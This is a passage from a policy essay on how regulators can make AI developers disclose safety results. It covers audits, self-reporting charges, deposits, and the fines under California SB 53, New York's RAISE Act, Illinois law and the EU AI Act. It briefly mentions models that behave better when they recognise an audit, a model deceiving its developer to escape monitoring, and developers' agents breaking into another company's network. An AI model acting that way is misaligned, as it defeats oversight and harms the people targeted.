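Suppose the regulator promises to charge $80 million for non-disclosure. A developer that does the work expects to pay $75 million in total, including the cost of the work, while one that doesn't pays $80 million, so the developer does the work. Half of the developers that do the work still can't prove they did it, and each of them pays $80 million for a model that does $20 million of harm. The regulator knows this and will be tempted to reduce the charge, but if developers expect a reduction, they won't do the work.

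Hidden effort of this kind (economists call the problem *moral hazard*) doesn't always make a promise valuable. Hancart gives another example in which an employee can invest in his skills unseen, and the employer still gains nothing by committing in advance. His general condition for this result is that a small change in the rule must not make people switch abruptly to something the rule-maker dislikes. The safety-work example fails this condition because the developer stops doing the work if the charge for silence falls even slightly below $70 million.

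### Checking only some claims

The regulator may have to pay for checks itself. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a lender can find out what a borrower earned only by paying for an audit. Under the cheapest contract, the lender sets a fixed repayment and audits only the borrowers who say they can't afford it. An AI regulator could similarly accept the highest charge without an audit and check developers that claim to owe less.

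The regulator need not check every claim if it can punish false ones. Suppose the five developers state their own harm, each check costs the regulator $15 million, and a developer caught lying pays $160 million in total. The worst developer, which would pay $100 million if it told the truth, has the most to gain by lying. To deter it from claiming $10 million, the regulator must check such claims 60 percent of the time, which raises the expected payment from lying to $100 million (10 + 0.6 × 150). It must check claims of $40 million half the time. On average, the regulator makes about 2.2 checks a year and spends $33 million, compared with $60 million if it checks all four lower claims. But if no developer could pay more than $100 million, the regulator would have to check all four.

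Random audits achieve little when the regulator can afford few of them and the law limits fines. *Information Matters* (Dunkle Werner and Qiu, 2025) simulated audits of methane leaks from oil and gas wells, using estimates of what it costs to stop the leaks. Auditing 1 percent of wells at random achieved 0.3 percent of the gain from an ideal policy that could never work in practice. When auditors used remote measurements to choose the wells, the figure rose to 16 percent, even with moderate fees.

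An AI regulator could target audits at developers with large unexplained computing capacity, staff complaints, or public test results that don't match their reports. These signs are probably less reliable than a measured gas leak, so the gain from targeting could be smaller.

Developers can also mislead an auditor about how people use a system. In deVadoss's model, a company declares the mix of tasks its system handles, and the auditor tests the system on that mix. The company can improve its result by overstating the share of easy tasks, so the regulator compares the declaration with real use and fines the company for any difference. The fine grows with the square of the misstatement, while the gain from a small misstatement grows in proportion to its size. Suppose that overstating the share of easy tasks by *x* earns the company $100 million × *x* and leads to a fine of $1 billion × *x*².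 The company gains most by overstating the share by 5 percentage points. A fine ten times as large reduces the best overstatement to half a point, but no finite increase reduces it to zero.

deVadoss also proposes an audit that a model can't recognize. The auditor secretly chooses a random sample of real requests, publishes a code that fixes the choice, and examines the results only afterwards. Because the model can't tell which requests are in the sample, it can't behave better on those. Someone independent still has to judge the results, and a danger that never arises in ordinary use won't appear in the sample. deVadoss tested these ideas only on synthetic data, without any AI model.

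### Charging less for self-reporting

A regulator can reduce the number of checks by giving violators a reason to report themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the authority examines each company with probability *p* and fines violators *s*. A company that reports its own violation pays *r* and avoids examination, so a company that cares only about the average cost reports if

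*r* ≤ *ps*.

A violator that faces a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine will report itself if the charge for doing so is no more than $1 million. With a charge of $1 million, breaking the rule costs the violator the same on average as it did before, so self-reporting does not weaken deterrence.

Self-reporting saves the authority money because it has fewer companies to examine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule and each examination costs $50,000. Without self-reporting, examining 10 percent of companies costs $5 million. If all 200 violators report, the authority examines 10 percent of the other 800, for $4 million. Processing reports also costs money, which could cancel the saving when violations are minor. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay $1 million for certain instead of facing a 10 percent chance of paying $10 million.

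Under this system all guilty companies report, so if examiners sometimes find violations that never happened, the only companies they fine for hiding a violation are innocent. Kaplow and Shavell show that such mistakes still increase the advantage of self-reporting, because the authority must examine companies more often to keep the same deterrence and so saves more by not examining those that report.

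The charge for reporting should rise as evidence accumulates. A developer whose agents have broken into another company's network might face a 10 percent chance of discovery on the first day and an 80 percent chance once the victim has traced the attack. If the fine is $10 million, the charge could rise from $1 million to $8 million. Kaplow and Shavell similarly suggest giving criminals a large reduction in punishment for confessing before the police have much evidence and a small one later.

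They think that real reductions are often too small to make reporting worthwhile. Some violators also underestimate their chance of being caught, and others don't know that they have broken a rule. An AI developer that hasn't searched its logs may not know either. If the fine applies only to known violations, a developer can avoid it by not looking. If the fine applies whether or not the developer knew, one that suspects a violation can't avoid the fine that way, although it still has to pay for the search.

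The developer's wealth also limits the charge. A company worth $20 billion with a 10 percent chance of being caught will pay at most about $2 billion to report, however much harm it has done.

### Hospitals and foreign exporters

A small penalty can greatly increase reporting when reporting costs little, as American hospitals show. Few hospitals reported on the quality of their care under a voluntary program that began in 2003. A law passed that year reduced the annual increase in Medicare payments by 0.4 percentage points for hospitals that didn't report ten measures, and nearly all eligible hospitals soon did. Congress later raised the reduction to 2 percentage points. The penalty depended on whether a hospital reported, not on its results, so it was closer to a fine for non-disclosure than to a charge for harm. Because Medicare was already paying these hospitals, it could withhold money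 without an inspection or a lawsuit. A government that buys AI services could do the same to its suppliers, but it has less influence over developers that sell mainly to others.

US antidumping cases are closer to a worst-case presumption. When American producers complain that a foreign company is selling below a fair price, the Commerce Department asks exporters for their prices and costs. If an exporter doesn't cooperate as well as it can, the law allows the department to choose, from the available facts, those that count against the exporter. The resulting duty can be as high as the one the American producers alleged. The law treats exporters that the department didn't select for examination differently, and they usually pay a duty based on the average for those it did examine.

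An AI regulator could copy this distinction by reserving the harshest presumption for developers that ignore a specific request they are able to answer. Deciding who is able to answer is difficult. An exporter with poor records may get the same high duty as one that hid good records, and a high duty on an uncooperative exporter is weak evidence that it was selling below a fair price.

### When penalties and mandates backfire

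A regulator can force developers to report without making the reports useful. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) study banks that could detect money laundering better by sharing what they know about risky customers. A bank that reports a risk pays to investigate it and may reveal its methods to competitors, while all the banks share the benefit. Banks therefore understate the risks they see, and the combined estimates can be worse than those each bank would make honestly on its own.

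In simulations on 1.4 million synthetic transactions, banks that shared nothing achieved 54 percent of the best possible outcome. Mandatory sharing, which is costly to comply with, raised this only to 56 percent, while a scheme that rewarded accurate reports reached 87 percent. The mandate therefore achieved little more than no sharing, but it didn't leave the banks worse off, as the paper's title might suggest it did. According to the introduction, sharing does worse than no sharing when competition is intense and participation is voluntary.

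The successful scheme scores each bank's estimate once investigators have established the truth. The penalty is the square of the difference between the bank's estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the payment is illegal and 0 if not. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a payment is illegal. Its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 30 percent and 0.25 if it reports 10 percent, so it does best by reporting honestly. AI developers could share warnings about weaknesses under such a scheme if someone later confirmed which warnings were right, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

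Penalties can also weaken when the body that sets them profits from the activity. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires creators to label content made with AI. Suppose an AI-made video attracts 1.5 times as much engagement as a human-made one, but a label cuts this by 40 percent, to 0.9. A creator who hides the AI use has a 40 percent chance of escaping detection and, if caught, loses 20 percent of engagement on top of the label's effect. Hiding it therefore gives an average of about 1.03, compared with 0.9 for labeling, so the platform needs a penalty of more than about 0.22 on creators it catches to make labeling worthwhile.

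As AI content improves, creators gain more by hiding its origin, so the platform would need a larger penalty to stop them. But the platform earns less from labeled content, and in the model its most profitable penalty eventually falls to zero. Labeling rules always make AI use more visible and reduce creators' total profit. Wu and colleagues' result covers only the platform's profit, not which penalty is best for the public. Still, it suggests that an industry body or a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed might relax penalties just as the technology becomes more powerful.

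### Bonds and safe harbours

A scheme can make membership more attractive instead of penalizing developers that stay out. Kolt and colleagues suggest a *safe harbour*, modeled on rules in environmental and financial regulation, that would protect developers from legal liability arising from their reports. If reporting a near miss would expose a developer to $3 million in expected lawsuits, and hiding it carried a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine (an expected cost of $1 million), the developer would hide it even if the regulator charged nothing for reporting. If the safe harbour removed the $3 million, the developer would report for any charge up to $1 million. Protection from liability for the harm itself would leave victims without compensation and give developers less reason to take care, so a safer version would bar only the use of the report as evidence.

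Kolt and colleagues propose that members of a voluntary scheme pay a deposit. Suppose each developer pays in $50 million and gets back $10 million a year as long as it reports in good faith. A developer that breaks the rules after two years loses the remaining $30 million. The deposit gives members a reason to report honestly, but a developer that never joins has no deposit to lose, so the scheme needs some other benefit to attract members.

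The two measures also appeal to different developers. A deposit costs little to a developer that expects to keep the rules, but one that thinks it has an even chance of breaking them in the first year expects to lose $25 million. Customers could then reasonably treat refusal to pay the deposit as a bad sign, which would push more developers to join. A safe harbour is worth most to developers with the most incidents to report. It could bring in valuable information about accidents, but membership would be poor evidence that a developer is safe.

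## What the law charges AI developers for silence

The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, require developers to report certain facts and set a maximum fine for those that don't. None of them uses deposits or average-based penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
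| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for signatories of the EU code |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | The Commission can test the model |
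| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to report, and what

The Californian law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

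New York and Illinois copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk and lets a state office add reporting duties later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them.

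A developer that released a frontier model weeks before publishing its safety results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now risk a fine. It could still claim that the model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did of GPT-4.1. That claim now depends on how much compute was used to train the model, but none of the three states requires developers to publish that amount. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations for changing the definitions by January 2027, and in doing so it has to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

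European law covers more models because its threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test. Developers must notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold. Developers of models below the threshold still have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Most of the safety information goes to the Commission's AI Office, so the public may see little of it.

### What developers still decide for themselves

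The state laws require a developer to report the assessments it makes under a framework that it writes itself. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. The law doesn't define an adequate assessment or name a test that every developer must run. Matthews and Postlewaite analyzed a similar situation, in which a duty to disclose results without a duty to test can lead a seller to test less.

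Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks. This makes a framework more credible than an ordinary promise, but it also puts developers that make precise commitments at greater risk of a fine. A developer that promises to pause training if a model reaches a stated score risks a $1 million fine if it continues, while one that says it "may consider" a pause faces almost no risk.

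A developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That should end unexplained revisions, such as the four by xAI that Zhu found. But the law doesn't require a list of changes, so a developer could still justify a revision in general terms without mentioning the commitments it had weakened.

The three state laws define a serious incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins of summer 2026 physically hurt nobody, as far as is known, and cost far less than $1 billion. Unless the break-ins involved that kind of deception, the developers probably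 had no duty to report them to California. This makes it less likely that they came forward because of SB 53.

Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger security. They must describe each redaction and its reason as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. In California and New York, no outsider routinely compares the redacted version with the full text.

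### The Illinois audits

Each large developer in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must be able to see all the material it reasonably needs, including the full text of redacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

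These rules address several of the problems with private audits described earlier, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and doesn't have to name others it approached. The law also lets state officials see only a redacted report, so they may have to rely on the auditor's judgment about anything the developer removed.

The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following that framework. The auditor could still notice if a developer left a required assessment out of its report, which readers of a system card usually can't do.

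### What the fines amount to

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and has grown since. At that rate, a developer takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. For the smallest company that counts as large under the state laws, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

Legislators in California and New York reduced the maximum fines before the laws took effect. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and made summaries of internal-use risks confidential, according to an analysis for the state legislature. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment to that law cut both of its maximum fines by nine-tenths, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

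SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $139 million, so these fines could have reached about $14 million and $42 million.

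Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue would lose $20 million in business by reporting a bad test result. Once all three state laws apply, it could owe at most $3 million for a first failure to report and $7 million for a later one, so it would save money by keeping quiet even if it were certain to pay. In Europe its maximum fine would be $600 million, so it should report if it thinks the chance of the Commission imposing that fine is above about 3 percent.

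This comparison leaves out the public's reaction to learning that a developer concealed a result. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would expose the concealment, and customers might then punish the company far more than the court could. The penalty also depends on how violations are counted, and none of the state laws specifies whether a report with five missing results counts as one violation or five.

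The same problem arises on a smaller scale with audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate access would cost $1 million or more, at least as much as the maximum fine for skipping the first Illinois audit. Later fines can reach $3 million, so skipping audits year after year would make little financial sense.

The fines also distinguish poorly between silence, lateness and lies. Within each state, a large developer faces the same maximum fine whether it publishes nothing, publishes a month late or knowingly publishes a false result, although the penalty should vary with severity. The European maximum is also the same for all three. As written, the AI laws give a developer with a terrible result little reason to prefer silence to a lie, though other laws against fraud may do so. Unraveling depends on the ban on false statements, but the ban excuses false statements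 that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The state fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with less than $500 million in revenue can train a frontier model. It must then publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but these laws set no fine if it does neither.

### Whether silence counts against a developer

None of the three state laws lets a regulator presume that an unreported result is bad. The attorney general has to prove that the developer broke a duty, and the court sets a penalty based on the severity of the violation. American courts can sometimes assume that evidence a party destroyed was unfavorable to that party, but only once there is a lawsuit. The state laws also don't raise the penalty for non-disclosure as better developers disclose, as an average-based penalty would.

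New York and Illinois require each large developer to file a statement that names its owners and contacts. Both states will publish lists of the developers that have filed, which will make it easy to see which have not. A developer that doesn't file can't lawfully operate a frontier model in the state and may owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The statement currently contains nothing about safety. If the lists also showed who had completed each required test, customers could tell which developers were withholding results.

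The states also divide the cost of running the scheme among large developers. If one doesn't file and the state can't collect that developer's share, the developers that did file may have to pay it, which is the opposite of what an average-based penalty does.

The European compute threshold is the closest thing to a worst-case presumption. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a company whose model in the EU exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has the full safety duties unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The law treats a large model as risky until the developer shows otherwise, so a developer that offers no evidence keeps the duties. But the presumption depends on compute, so it has no effect on a developer that conceals how much it used.

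Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or denies access to a model for testing (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu). It can use this power only if it knows what to request. The provision resembles the American antidumping rule that reserves harsh treatment for exporters who don't cooperate, except that the Commission has to show a breach and can't assume the facts it was denied.

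### Signing the European code

Developers can choose how to show that they comply with the European rules. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that signed all three chapters.

The safety chapter is more demanding than SB 53 in several ways. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, and the chapter recommends allowing at least 20 working days for these tests before release. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, even if no one is hurt, so the code probably covers some of the 2026 break-ins that Californian law does not.

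Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright provisions overreach and saying other parts would harm innovation.

A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act. According to the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, it should explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies. Cicala and colleagues similarly proposed that inspectors concentrate on companies that haven't certified.

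Meta's refusal is weak evidence either way about its safety work. In Cramton and Palfrey's model, what a refusal implies depends on who loses most by refusing. If the extra requests that follow a refusal mainly trouble developers with something to hide, those developers have the strongest reason to sign, and a refusal could even suggest confidence. But if the code's commitments are harder to meet than the requests, careless developers would refuse. Meta was also releasing model weights openly at the time, which gives a developer less control over how people use its models and may make incidents harder to track. xAI's stated reasons for signing only one chapter concern copyright more than safety.

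The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Another regulation, on how the Commission tests models and conducts cases, took effect on 10 August 2026. It covers the appointment of independent experts, companies' right to respond to preliminary findings, and time limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The law firm CMS wrote that the draft would let the Commission demand access to a model's source code and weights.

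As of December 2026, neither the Commission nor California appears to have announced a fine, under Article 101 or SB 53 respectively. Four months is a short time for a European case, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. The Commission need not publish its requests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta has received more than its competitors. The extra scrutiny may put pressure on Meta without giving customers any new information.

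### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Meta and xAI signed the accord, although Meta had refused the European code and xAI had accepted only part of it. The accord and the code cover different things, but the accord's lack of legal consequences probably made it easier to sign. A developer whose safety work is poor could sign it as easily as one whose work is good, so customers should not infer much from a signature. They would learn more if the auditors published their findings, including the unfavorable ones.

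### Data disclosures that arrived late or said little

The first evidence of how developers respond to these duties comes from rules about training data. Since August 2025, European law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, using the Commission's template. For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers who didn't.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data in other documents. OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code, so signing it made no visible difference.

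Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five existing summaries, mostly from developers of open-source models. Four passed, including one from Hugging Face and one from the Swiss AI project, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The researchers argue that if small teams can produce a good summary, rich companies can too. That is convincing about the effort of writing a summary, but less relevant to the risk of having others read it. That risk is small for a project that already publishes its data and could be very large for a company facing copyright lawsuits.

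In this case, a legal duty without a fine was not enough to make leading developers disclose. Some of them may have been waiting to see how the Commission would interpret the template, but small developers disclosed without waiting. The same companies' disclosures now that fines are possible will be a better test of Article 101 than their behavior in the first year.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, but it sets no penalty of its own. Developers must state, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. A developer might write that it used publicly available text, some of which may be protected by copyright. Almost every large developer could truthfully write the same, so readers would learn very little about any one of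 them.

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term *specification gap* for this mismatch between a law's aims and the facts it requires developers to disclose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs a way to enter its text and get a yes or no. Even a complete and accurate summary of data sources can't tell her.

Shen and colleagues also point to an *enforcement gap*, because outsiders can rarely check such a summary by testing the model. A model can learn from a book without repeating it. Even if a regulator confirms that a developer used every source it listed, the developer may have left others out. The regulator has to guess which ones to look for. No test of a model can show whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges may have to come from people who know the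 facts, such as data suppliers and data labelers.

Employees could play the same part for safety reports. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities, and Illinois has similar rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no such protections. These protections could matter more than the size of a small fine to a developer deciding whether to hide a result, because they raise the chance that someone will find out.

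### The case against heavier fines

The simplest objection to heavier fines is that they burden companies. In Europe, the €15 million alternative is more than 3 percent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in principle lose 30 percent of it, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes an emerging patchwork of state laws and notes that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The patchwork is less of a problem for frontier developers, because the three states use nearly the same definitions and accept system cards as transparency reports, so a developer can write one document for all of them and meet the shortest deadline.

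In the United States, companies can also argue that a duty to report violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts are usually more willing to uphold a duty to state plain facts about a product than a duty to express an opinion. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A model's release date is a fact, but a developer's account of how it judges catastrophic risk is closer to the reports in that case. Heavier fines would give companies more reason to bring such a challenge, but xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025 even though that law's fines are light. The company also argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

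A duty to report facts that can be checked, such as test scores, the number of runs and training compute, would probably be easier to defend than a duty to describe an approach to risk. It would also be more useful to readers.

Security concerns justify limiting what developers publish more than they justify limiting fines. If a company faced a ruinous penalty for redacting too much, it might publish details that help attackers. The state laws reduce this risk by allowing redactions and by keeping incident reports out of public records. A regulator could also impose heavy fines only for withholding information from officials or auditors who can keep it secret. The government's files would then become a more attractive target for spies and criminals, so officials would need better security.

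Heavier fines could also reduce what developers promise and what they look for. If the fine for breaking a framework were $600 million instead of $1 million, developers' lawyers would remove commitments that the law didn't require. If a bad assessment could lead to such a fine, some developers would make fewer assessments. Both effects are weaker when the law specifies the duty. If the law requires developers to run a named test and report the number of runs, they can't avoid a fine by writing a vaguer framework or doing fewer runs. A legislature that wanted to raise fines could therefore start with duties like these and keep the lower maximum for promises that developers write themselves.
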